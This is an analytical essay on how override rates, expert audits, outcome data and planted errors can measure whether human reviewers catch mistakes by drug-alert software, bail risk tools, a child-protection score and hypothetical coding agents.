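Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily catch more errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes of seven students did slightly worse because most students were making the same mistake. In a field experiment that followed, 290 annotators all labelled sets in which 20% of the cells were cancerous. Some got feedback on a separate set of images with the same share of cancers, and others on a set in which half were cancerous. The second group missed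 fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Two teams reviewing the same system could therefore have different override rates just because they had recently seen different examples.

### Do alarm limits work?

A common recommendation is to set limits on the override rate and investigate when it crosses them. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* suggests that a rate consistently below 5% may indicate rubber-stamping where some disagreement would be normal. Some compliance guidance adds an upper limit of 20% or 30%, above which the system may be performing badly.

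All three agents have an override rate of 3%, so a minimum of 5% triggers an alarm for all of them and a minimum of 2% for none. At 5%, the alarm is false for Agent A and correct for Agent B. For Agent C, the alarm correctly indicates that reviewers are missing errors, but it doesn't show that they are also blocking 250 harmless actions. ThinkTech acknowledges that a low rate could mean the AI is highly accurate.

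The upper limit works even less well. Agent B is wrong 20% of the time, yet its override rate never gets near the limit. If its reviewers started catching every error and blocking nothing else, the rate would rise to 20% and could set off the alarm just as oversight began to work. For drug alerts, where O'Sullivan and colleagues estimated an average override rate of 79.8%, the alarm would sound almost constantly.

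Kovrr also recommends checking how often reviewers were right when they disagreed with the AI. Agent B's reviewers were right 91% of the time (272 of 300) and Agent C's 17% (50 of 300). Used alone, this measure favours Agent B's reviewers, even though they let through 1,728 errors and Agent C's let through only 50. Kovrr pairs it with planted errors, which would reveal that Agent B's reviewers were missing many mistakes.

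Fixed limits can still draw attention to a sudden change, such as a jump from 3% to 8% in the week after an update. For judging the level of the rate, it is better to compare it with a measured error rate. Subtracting e from both sides of the equation gives

r − e = (1 − e)·f − e·(1 − h)

so the override rate minus the error rate equals the mistaken overrides minus the missed errors, each as a share of all outputs. If an audit finds that Agent B is wrong 20% of the time and its override rate is 3%, its reviewers must be missing errors in at least 17% of actions, even if every override was correct. The same subtraction shows that Agent C's reviewers are wrongly blocking at least 2% of actions. A result of zero is not a clean bill of health, though. Agent A scores zero, but so would an agent with 300 wrong actions whose reviewers caught 150 of them and blocked 150 harmless ones.

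### What other measurements add

An audit of a random sample of all outputs, including accepted ones, can estimate e, h and f together if the auditors judge each output independently. But the sample has to be large. A random sample of 200 of Agent C's accepted actions would contain about one missed error on average, and there is a 36% chance that it would contain none. By the arithmetic Lijo uses for certifying AI drafts, auditors would have to check about 600 accepted actions and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% are wrong.

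Later outcomes, such as a deleted branch that somebody needed, give only a lower bound on e(1 − h), the errors that got through, because some errors do no visible damage. They also can't establish f for a system that takes actions, because a blocked action never runs and nobody sees what it would have done.

Planted errors measure h directly, at least for errors of the kind planted. They leave e and f unknown. If the organisation also measures f, for example by inserting outputs known to be right, it can calculate the error rate from the log:

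e = (r − f)/(h − f)

For Agent B this gives (0.03 − 0.0035)/(0.136 − 0.0035) = 20%, as it should. When most overrides are mistaken, a small error in f can change the result a lot. If a test measured Agent C's f as 2% instead of 2.5%, the calculated error rate would rise from 1% to about 2%.

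## Checking whether overrides were right: the evidence from drug alerts

To find out whether a doctor was right to override a drug alert, someone has to judge the case from the patient's record. Researchers have done this for several thousand overrides in hospitals and clinics. They usually find that at least half were appropriate, though the share ranges from almost none to almost all depending on the type of alert. Most of these studies leave out the alerts that doctors obeyed, which limits what we can learn from them about the software or the doctors.

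### How an audit works

Auditors review only a sample of alerts, because reading the patient's record for every one would take too long. How they choose the sample affects which doctors the findings apply to. Slight and colleagues, for example, sampled only doctors who overrode many alerts, so their findings may not hold for a typical doctor.

The auditors then write criteria for an appropriate override, preferably before they see any cases. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies of overrides, including one by Wong and colleagues in the intensive care units of a Boston hospital. Wong's team wrote separate criteria for each type of alert. The criteria included whether the patient had tolerated the drug before and whether the drug was for comfort at the end of life. For drugs that can disturb the heart's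 rhythm, they also included the patient's QTc interval, a measurement from a heart tracing that signals danger when it is too long. Slight and colleagues relied more on the pair of drugs involved. Their panel classed an override as inappropriate if it let through a combination such as sildenafil with tamsulosin, which can cause a sharp fall in blood pressure.

At least two experts should judge each case independently, with a third to settle disagreements. In Wong's study the first two were pharmacists and the third was a physician. Researchers usually report the experts' agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

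κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two reviewers who each approved 80% of cases at random would agree on 68% of them (0.8² + 0.2²). If two reviewers with the same approval rates agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.53, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Poly and colleagues found very high kappas, between 0.79 and 0.97. But kappa measures only whether reviewers apply the criteria in the same way. Two pharmacists working from the same list of dangerous drug pairs will agree even if the list is out of date.

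### Judging the alert and the response separately

Overriding a valid alert can be good care. A doctor warned that two drugs interact may have no better option than to prescribe both and order a blood test. An auditor who asks only whether the override was appropriate will approve it, just as they would approve overriding an alert that made no sense for the patient.

Allison McCoy and colleagues at Vanderbilt University published a framework in 2012 that separates the two. Reviewers decide whether the alert was appropriate for the patient, and then whether the doctor's response was. Park and colleagues applied it to their 382 alerts from the emergency department in Seoul, with these results:

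| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate alert | Success: the doctor follows good advice (13) | Non-adherence: the doctor overrides good advice (15) |
| Inappropriate alert | Justifiable override: the doctor overrides bad advice (340) | Unintended adverse consequence: the doctor follows bad advice (8) |

In the remaining six cases the alert was inappropriate, but the reviewers couldn't decide about the response.

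Unlike an override rate, these counts show how often the software and the doctors were each wrong. The software's error rate was 93% (354 of 382 alerts). Doctors correctly overrode 96% of the inappropriate alerts (340 of 354) and mistakenly overrode 54% of the appropriate ones (15 of 28), so they were clearly reacting to something in the alerts or the patients. The 54% is a rough estimate because only 28 alerts were appropriate, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%. The reviewers also agreed much less than in most studies, with a kappa of 0.47 for the alerts and 0.28 for the responses, and the sample covered only alerts that doctors often overrode.

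The table's labels treat overriding an appropriate alert as a failure, which isn't always fair. McCoy's team tested the framework on 487 alerts about patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. According to HealthExec's *JAMIA*, a news report on the study, reviewers considered 391 of the alerts appropriate and 96 (20%) false. Doctors initially overrode 400 alerts, at least 304 of which must have been appropriate, since only 96 were false. The reviewers found only 82 responses inappropriate, so at least 222 overrides of appropriate alerts were acceptable.

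Timing probably explains many of them. Doctors changed or stopped 228 of the drugs within 24 hours, so some were following the advice later, perhaps after checking a test result. Counting every appropriate override as a wrong alert would make at least 318 of the 487 alerts (65%) wrong, more than three times the number the reviewers found.

### How often overrides are appropriate

Most studies check only whether the override was right. Karen Nanji and colleagues carried out two of the largest. Their hospital study, summarized by the US government's AHRQ PSNet in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), covered three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Doctors overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and about 60% of the overrides the team audited were appropriate.

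The outpatient study found both a lower override rate and a lower share of appropriate overrides. HealthExec's *Study* reports that prescribers overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, or 53%. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* reports that an average of 53% of the overrides were appropriate, ranging from 12% for alerts about kidney function to 92% for allergy alerts.

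Slight and colleagues classed 338 of 496 drug-interaction overrides (68.2%) as appropriate. That result relies on what prescribers said they would do, and they carried out the intended action in only 214 of the 338 cases. If an override justified by a planned action is appropriate only when the prescriber takes that action, the share falls to 43% (214 of 496).

The type of alert makes a large difference. The table below shows the lowest and highest shares of appropriate overrides among the individual studies that Poly and colleagues list. (The ranges in their abstract differ for allergy, interaction and kidney alerts. For kidney alerts, for instance, the abstract gives a minimum of 27%, although the review also lists the outpatient figure of 12%.)

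| Alert type | Lowest share appropriate | Highest share appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83% | 100% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% |
| Drug dose | 43.9% | 88.8% |
| Drug interaction | 0% | 84% |
| Kidney function | 12% | 87.5% |
| Older patients | 14.3% | 57% |

Overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts were consistently judged appropriate at high rates, so hospitals looking for useless alerts could reasonably start with those. The range for interaction alerts is harder to use. The 0% comes from a study of overrides for which doctors had chosen the reason "Inaccurate warning", and only 15 of those concerned interactions. Poly and colleagues also list 12% for interaction overrides in Nanji's outpatient study, against 68.2% in Slight's. Both studies covered outpatients from 2009 to 2011, and they share several authors. Sampling probably doesn't explain the gap, because Slight's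 team picked the heaviest overriders, who would be expected to do worse. Stricter criteria in Nanji's study could explain part of it, but Slight's figure is still 43% after checking whether doctors did what they promised, far above 12%.

In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78.2% of alerts about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with weak kidneys. Auditors found only 85 of 289 overrides (29.4%) appropriate, so most of the overridden alerts were right. Most of the appropriate overrides involved a temporary dip or fluctuation in the patient's kidney function.

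The high figure of 87.5% for appropriate overrides comes from Wong's intensive care study. In an earlier study by the same team at the same hospital, the figure was 27%. Between the two studies, the hospital replaced its own carefully tuned software with a commercial system, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. Unlike the old software, the new system warned about routine orders for minerals such as potassium. These warnings made up half of the kidney overrides in the later study, and doctors were right to dismiss them. The share of appropriate overrides therefore more than tripled largely because the software had become worse, and a hospital could be badly mistaken if it took a rising share as a sign of more careful doctors.

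In the studies of drug interaction alerts that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%. Because the range is so wide, a hospital has to audit its own overrides rather than rely on another hospital's figure, and publish its criteria alongside the result.

### Do inappropriate overrides harm patients?

Wong and colleagues checked whether patients had more adverse drug events, which are injuries caused by a medicine, after overrides that experts had judged inappropriate. Poly and colleagues report that Wong's team found 16.5 potential or definite events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were about six times higher when the override was inappropriate. The reviewers who looked for events didn't know whether the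 override had been judged appropriate, so that judgement couldn't influence what they found.

The two headline rates are less simple than they look. Both match the plain average of the rates for five types of alert:

| Alert type | Events per 100 inappropriate overrides | Events per 100 appropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| Drug interaction | 11.4 | 2.0 |
| Drug dose | 17.6 | 11.1 |
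| Older patients | 11.1 | 0 |
| Kidney function | 30.8 | 0 |
| Plain average | 16.5 | 2.74 |

This kind of average gives the study's 21 overrides of alerts about older patients the same weight as its roughly 1,800 interaction overrides. A hospital estimating how many injuries follow its own inappropriate overrides should use the rate for each alert type and treat the rates for the smaller groups as very uncertain.

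The sixfold difference also doesn't prove that inappropriate overrides caused the injuries. Of the 56 events, 52 were classed as "potential", meaning that something other than the drug could have been responsible. The most common serious event was a prolonged QTc interval, and the researchers counted any reading above 500 milliseconds as an event. Their criteria for an appropriate override also included the interval before treatment. A patient who started with a long interval was therefore more likely to have an override classed as inappropriate and more likely to pass 500 milliseconds, regardless of the new drug's effect. The statistical adjustment did not include the starting interval. In the one life-threatening case, which ended in a cardiac arrest and the patient's death, the interval was already 535 milliseconds on admission.

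The team's earlier study supports the same conclusion but offers much less evidence. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in the intensive care unit* (2017) says that the researchers identified seven adverse drug events, which were more likely when doctors had wrongly overridden alerts. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that only five of their 44 studies examined clinical outcomes.

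The evidence supports using expert audits, since the overrides that experts reject seem to involve patients at greater risk. But it is too weak to show how much harm a hospital would prevent by stopping those overrides.

### What an audit of overrides leaves unknown

If the two main results of Nanji's hospital study can be combined, doctors would override 733 of every 1,000 alerts, about 440 appropriately and 293 inappropriately, and accept 267 that nobody audited. Between 44% and 71% of the alerts would then be wrong, depending on whether all or none of the accepted alerts were right. Doctors would have dismissed at least 52% of the right alerts (293 of 560).

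This calculation is invalid because the two percentages cover different alerts. The 73.3% is for allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. Poly and colleagues report that 96.5%, 62.0% and 98.0% of overrides for these types, respectively, were appropriate, and no realistic mixture of them averages 60%. The overall figure of about 60% is lower because it also includes other types, such as suggestions to change a drug because of the patient's kidney function, where only 2.2% of overrides were appropriate.

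The same reasoning works if we keep each type separate. Here, an alert counts as wrong if overriding it was appropriate, and right otherwise.

| Per 1,000 alerts of each type | Allergy | Interaction | Duplicate drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden appropriately | 790 | 423 | 509 |
| Overridden inappropriately | 29 | 259 | 10 |
| Accepted and not audited | 181 | 318 | 481 |
| Share of alerts that were wrong | 79% to 97% | 42% to 74% | 51% to 99% |
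| Share of right alerts that doctors dismissed | At least 14% | At least 45% | At least 2% |

For interaction alerts, the lower limit on the error rate assumes that all 318 accepted alerts were right, and the upper limit assumes that all of them were wrong (423 + 318 = 741). Doctors dismissed 259 right alerts and accepted at most 318 right ones, so they dismissed at least 45% of the right alerts (259 of 577). If every accepted alert was wrong, they dismissed all the right ones.

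Combining the three types gives a minimum between 8% and 39%, depending on how many alerts of each type the hospital had. The invalid calculation, which mixed up the denominators, gave a minimum of 52% and would have made the doctors look considerably worse than the evidence supports.

In general, if r is the override rate and a is the share of overrides that were appropriate, the error rate e must satisfy

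r·a ≤ e ≤ r·a + (1 − r)

The gap between the limits is 1 − *r*, the share of outputs that reviewers accepted. Auditing more overrides gives a more precise estimate of *a* but can't close this gap. The limits also depend on treating every appropriate override as evidence of a wrong alert, an assumption that would have been badly wrong for McCoy's kidney alerts. Auditors avoid that problem if they judge the alert separately from the override.

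For coding agents the gap is very large, because programmers accept nearly everything. Agent B, the hypothetical agent from the previous section, had 300 overrides in 10,000 actions, and 272 of those overrides were correct. An auditor who examined only the 300 overrides would learn only that the agent's error rate was between 2.7% and 99.7%. Drug-alert researchers can learn something from overrides alone only because doctors override so many alerts.

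### Auditing accepted alerts too

An audit limited to overrides misses wrong alerts that doctors follow. Following a wrong alert can deprive a patient of a drug they need or lead to too low a dose. In Park's sample, the reviewers could judge the responses to 21 alerts that doctors ended up following, and eight of those alerts (38%) were inappropriate.

Park and colleagues also judged the alert appropriate in 14 of the 200 logged overrides (7%) and 14 of the 182 logged acceptances (7.7%). The logged response was therefore almost no help in telling whether an alert was appropriate, partly because most of the apparent acceptances ended with the doctor re-entering the order.

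A much larger study found a similar pattern with a simpler test. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 allergy alerts at an Alabama hospital in 2023. Doctors overrode 98.9% of them. The researchers searched the hospital's records for earlier doses of the same drug, because a patient who has already taken a drug safely probably doesn't need the alert. They found an earlier dose for 70% of the overridden alerts. Subtracting from their totals gives 67% for the 1,074 accepted alerts. Doctors overrode 98.9% of alerts with an earlier dose and 98.8% of those without one.

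An earlier dose doesn't prove that the patient tolerated the drug, and may even have caused the allergy on record. For 52% of all alerts, though, the patient had received the drug after someone recorded the allergy, which is better evidence of tolerance. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital might be able to hide between 52% and 70% of the alerts safely. They acknowledge that doctors may be overriding most interruptions automatically. The nearly identical override rates fit that explanation, since doctors who judged each alert afresh should override more alerts about drugs the patient has already taken.

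Where acceptances are rare, a simple random sample will contain too few of them, so auditors should sample the two groups separately and then weight the results. Suppose a hospital logs 10,000 alerts, of which doctors override 9,000 and accept 1,000. Experts examine 200 from each group. They find that 180 of the overridden alerts were wrong (90%) and so were 80 of the accepted ones (40%). Scaled up to the whole log, the results are:

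| | Wrong alerts | Right alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 8,100 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Accepted | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Total | 8,500 | 1,500 | 10,000 |

The alerts' error rate is 85%. Doctors correctly overrode 95% of the wrong alerts (8,100 of 8,500) and mistakenly overrode 60% of the right ones (900 of 1,500). Pooling the 400 audited cases without weighting would have given an error rate of 65%, because accepted alerts made up half of the sample but only a tenth of the log. Auditing only the overrides would have shown only that the error rate was between 81% and 91%, and that doctors overrode between 47% and 100% of the right alerts.

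Sampling both groups also lets the organiser hide the doctor's response until the experts have judged the alert. They can then judge the response separately, including any test or dose change that followed. In an audit of overrides alone, the experts know that a colleague dismissed every alert, which may make them more inclined to find the alerts useless.

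## Judging overrides by what happened afterwards: courts and child protection

Expert auditors judge an override by what they think the reviewer should have done. If somebody records the consequences, researchers can use them to judge the override and rely less on expert opinion. Some of the best evidence of this kind comes from American bail hearings. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. In many places, a risk tool calculates a score from facts such as age and earlier arrests, and recommends release or detention to the judge. Courts then record whether a released defendant misses a hearing or is arrested again.

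### Outcomes that nobody sees

If a judge detains someone whom the tool would have released, the records can't show whether that person would have offended if released. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, gave this difficulty its name. The "labels" are the outcomes, and they are selective because the judges' decisions determine which outcomes can be observed.

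Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States. Their figures imply roughly these shares of all cases:

| | Judge releases | Judge detains |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends release | Agreement, outcome seen (74%) | Override, outcome not seen (10%) |
| Tool recommends detention | Override, outcome seen (9%) | Agreement, outcome not seen (7%) |

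About half of the overrides therefore have no observed outcome, and all of these are decisions to detain. A new arrest can show that a judge was wrong to release someone against the tool's advice. Nothing comparable can show that a detention was a mistake, so scoring judges by their known mistakes would give a perfect record to a judge who detained everybody.

Leaving out the detained defendants doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two defendants have the same low score, and the judge detains the one who has threatened a witness. The one who goes free is probably safer than the score suggests, so the tool looks more accurate than it would if both had gone free. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same gap in lending. Repayment records showed what happened when a loan officer approved a loan that the AI would have refused, but there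 were none for loans that the officer refused and the AI would have approved.

When a doctor overrides a drug alert, the patient takes the drug, and any injury can appear in the record. If the doctor obeys the alert, nobody finds out whether the drug would have been safe. With a coding agent, the outcome is missing when a reviewer refuses a command, because the command never runs.

### Comparing strict and lenient judges

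Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes if cases are assigned to judges at random. In the mid-Atlantic city, about 60 judges worked rotating shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place got a judge more or less at random. The judges therefore saw similar defendants on average, but some released just over 70% of them and others more than 95%.

If a judge released everyone, that judge's cases would show the misconduct rate for all defendants, including those whom other judges would have detained. Misconduct here means missing a hearing or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends. No judge in the city released everyone overall, so Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, fitted a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The estimated misconduct rate for all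 defendants was 14.7%. They then did the same for defendants with scores below various cut-offs. For those whom the tool recommended releasing, a little over 80% of the total, the estimate was 13.8%.

These estimates show how the tool would have performed alone. The comparison with each judge is

Δ = M(judge) − M(tool at the same release rate)

where M is the misconduct rate among released defendants. A judge who releases 80% of defendants and has a misconduct rate of 17% does about three percentage points worse than the tool would have done by releasing the 80% with the lowest scores. Holding the release rate fixed matters because a judge may override the tool just to release more people than its designers would. That is a different preference, and doesn't mean the judge is worse at predicting who will offend.

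The method works only if assignment is close to random, the line stays reliable beyond the most lenient judges, and judges disagree with each other. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) deals with cases where experts all make the same decision. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, there are no records of what such defendants do after release, and comparing judges can't fill that gap.

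The recorded outcome must also match what the reviewers are supposed to achieve. The law allows bail judges in this city to consider only the risk of misconduct. Sentencing judges and college admissions officers can have several legitimate aims, so a worse result on one measure could reflect a different priority.

Many older methods also assume that a lenient judge releases everyone a strict judge would, plus some riskier people. If so, misconduct should rise with the release rate. It didn't in this city, which suggests that the judges differed in skill as well as strictness. The line-fitting method allows for differences in skill.

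### What happened when judges overrode the algorithm

The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate (standard error about six points). On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had picked people to release at random (standard error 14 points).

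Despite their experience, the judges appear to have done worse than chance on average. Among the people they released, 15.9% committed misconduct, against an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. This implies that the people they detained were safer, on average, than the people they released. With 83% released, the implied misconduct rate for the detained group is about 9% ((14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9)/0.17). That figure is very rough, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% estimate would change it by about six points.

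The main result is more robust. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and considered the best and worst cases for everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, the figure was 91%. These results depend on random assignment. Without it, assuming the best or the worst about every detained defendant only narrows the share of underperforming judges to between 0% and 98%.

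The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records, so no one could have identified them from an override log without outcomes. The two groups differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people whom pretrial staff had flagged for reasons such as posing a threat to others, although these flags did predict misconduct.

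The weaker judges also overreacted to news. After police arrested an unrelated defendant for a serious violent crime committed while on release, these judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rates barely changed. Years of experience and political affiliation made no detectable difference to which group a judge was in, but former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

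These comparisons are weaker evidence than the 90% figure. The researchers put a judge in the better group if the estimated probability that the judge underperformed the algorithm was below 90%, so the group can include judges who probably did worse than the algorithm. Judges in the better group also ordered supervision and drug or alcohol treatment more often. If such conditions prevent misconduct, some of these judges' advantage came from the conditions they set, and the researchers' method wrongly attributes it to their choice of whom to release.

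The method also can't reliably grade individuals. The judges averaged about 610 cases each, but the researchers still considered most estimates for individual judges too imprecise. A manager with a few hundred outcomes per reviewer shouldn't use them to rank staff.

### A trial with a different result

In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw a risk tool's recommendation (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). The judge then either released the defendant on a signature or required cash bail, a deposit the defendant must pay to go free.

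Randomisation makes it possible to compare decisions with and without advice even though some outcomes are missing. Let q be the share of defendants who would offend if released on a signature, m the share whom the judge released and who did offend, and d the share given cash bail. The judge made a mistake with the m people who offended. Among those given cash bail, q − m would have offended, so the other d − (q − m) didn't need it. Adding the two kinds of mistake gives

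errors = 2m + d − q

Nobody knows q, but random assignment should make it the same in both groups, so it cancels out when we subtract one group's errors from the other's. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without advice, the judge sets cash bail for 250, and 100 of those released offend. With advice, the judge sets cash bail for 260, and 90 of those released offend. Then 2m + d falls from 450 to 440, so the advice has prevented ten mistakes.

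In the real trial, the advice made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. The tool alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would not have offended. The Wisconsin tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. These results are compatible with the findings from the mid-Atlantic city, because a tool can be good at ranking people by risk and still recommend detaining too many of them. Ben-Michael and colleagues assessed the Wisconsin tool's recommendations as issued. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm adjusted to the same release rate, so a cut-off that was too strict would not have counted against the algorithm.

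The trial also shows that a judge's agreement with a recommendation can be weak evidence that the tool influenced the decision. Decisions went against the recommendation in 24.5% of cases when the judge had seen it and 30.1% when the judge hadn't, so most of the apparent acceptances would have happened without the tool. However, seeing some scores might change how a judge handles the other cases too. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) shows that the way researchers randomise cases among judges can lead them to underestimate a tool's effect.

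Evidence from other fields is also divided. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which hiring managers who often overrode an algorithm made worse hires. They cite another in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less than other patients did, perhaps because they knew more. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a paper on college admissions, also describes mixed evidence on whether experts correct an algorithm's flaws.

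### Judges drift back to old habits

Override rates can also change while the tool stays the same. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk assessment when deciding bail. Megan Stevenson found in a 2018 study that bail decisions changed markedly at first, but judges gradually returned to their earlier habits. An evaluation that covered only the first few months would have overstated the tool's lasting influence.

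Pressure on judges also affects whether they follow recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, then soon returned to normal. Misconduct hardly changed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that recommending leniency raised the number of lenient bail decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%, and suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. A release that goes wrong is presumably easier to defend if the tool advised it.

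### A faulty score in child protection

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether reviewers would catch a tool's errors. Workers on the county's child-protection hotline decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016 a tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home or be the subject of another call. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, and workers need a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate.

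For some time, the tool miscalculated certain inputs, often by recording zero where the family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Workers overrode 34% of all mandatory labels by not investigating the call, but they overrode 43% of the labels that were mistaken.

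Call workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. After the investigations, social workers opened a case or provided services for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. This supports the call workers' judgement, but selective labels limit this check too, because nobody visited the families whose calls they declined.

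Workers can correct a wrong score without noticing that it is wrong. Someone who relied on the call and the family's records, and paid little attention to the score, would also have investigated the families whose scores were too low. Among calls that deserved the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards, so the workers didn't ignore it completely. But the study can't show whether they spotted suspicious scores or had never relied much on the scores. Correcting individual cases also didn't necessarily alert anyone to the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have detected it if the tool had displayed its inputs.

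They attribute the good results partly to the workers' access to the original records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and newer staff might do less well. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* supports the idea that an independent view helps. In its experiments on legal judgements, people's verdicts were closer to what the testimony indicated when given before seeing incorrect AI advice than after.

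Reviewers in other agencies have been less willing to correct a tool. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, a risk tool for US immigration detention stopped recommending release in June 2017. Officers became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain, and supervisors overruled more of the releases that officers proposed. The Allegheny workers show that people can catch a tool's errors when they have separate information and are free to act on it. A programmer who sees only the agent's own summary of a command has much less information for judging that command.

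### When outcomes can replace an expert audit

Outcomes can replace an audit when the aim is to estimate the average value of many overrides, the organisation has one measurable goal, and cases reach reviewers at random. Few override logs meet all three conditions. Doctors prescribe for their own patients and programmers usually supervise their own agents, so a difference between two reviewers may come from the cases they handle. A company whose staff share a queue, such as insurance claims, could assign cases at random fairly easily. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, recommends randomly assigning advisers to students and recording what the algorithm showed each adviser.

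Unlike a court, a company using coding agents can run a refused command on a copy of the project and see what it would have done. This shows whether the command would have broken something, but someone still has to judge whether the programmer wanted the result.

The outcome of a single override is a poor guide to whether it was justified. If 14.7% of defendants would commit misconduct, about six out of seven released at random would commit none, so one release without misconduct is weak evidence that the judge reasoned well. An expert can instead examine what the judge knew at the time. Experts are also needed when reviewers rightly consider factors that the outcome doesn't measure, as hotline workers do when they take account of a recent investigation.

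An organisation can combine the two methods by using outcomes where they exist and sending the experts a larger share of the cases that have none. The cases without outcomes are detentions for a court, drug alerts that doctors obeyed for a hospital, and refused commands that nobody can safely rerun for a coding agent.

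## Measuring whether reviewers are still paying attention

Expert audits and later outcomes can show whether past decisions were good, but both take time. People who run a hospital's alerts or a team's coding agents also need to know whether reviewers are reading the outputs now. They can check the override log for signs of inattention, or insert an output they know is wrong and see who catches it.

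### Signs of alert fatigue in the log

Researchers have published many studies of alert fatigue but haven't agreed on how to tell whether a group of doctors has it. Ray and colleagues searched 22 systematic reviews and found a usable definition in only one, by Kane-Gill and colleagues (2017), which used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate. The number of alerts is at best a cause of fatigue, and the override rate depends on the software's errors as well as the doctors' attention.

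Comparing override rates across types of alert is more useful. Doctors who have stopped reading alerts will dismiss a serious interaction warning as readily as a notice about a duplicate drug, so Ray and colleagues argue that similar rates for every type are stronger evidence of fatigue than different rates are. In Nanji's outpatient study, their example of different rates, interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate, so doctors may have been underestimating interactions in particular. Making the severity clearer might help these doctors more than showing them fewer interaction alerts, which might achieve little and could remove warnings they need.

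Similar override rates across alert types don't prove fatigue, though. The types may all be equally useless, and rates that are all close to 100% can't differ by much. A more informative test compares alerts of one type that deserve different responses, such as allergy alerts for drugs the patient has already taken safely and for drugs that are new to them. If doctors override both equally often, they may not be reading the alerts.

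Ray and colleagues propose tracking fatigue over time by measuring the share of alerts that get an appropriate response. A statistically significant, sustained fall from an earlier baseline would count as fatigue, after allowing for other influences on doctors' engagement. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Its advantage is that it uses expert judgements of the responses, but it can also go wrong when the mix of alerts changes.

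Suppose a hospital shows 1,000 alerts a month, of which 800 are irrelevant and 200 valid. Doctors dismiss 90% of the irrelevant ones and heed 60% of the valid ones, so they respond appropriately to 840 alerts (84%). The hospital then switches on another 2,000 irrelevant alerts a month. Doctors start dismissing 98% of the irrelevant alerts and 70% of the valid ones, so they respond appropriately to 2,804 of 3,000 alerts (93%). The overall rate of appropriate responses has improved, yet doctors are dismissing 140 valid alerts a month instead of 80. Calculating the rate for valid alerts alone avoids this problem, because that rate falls from 60% to 30%.

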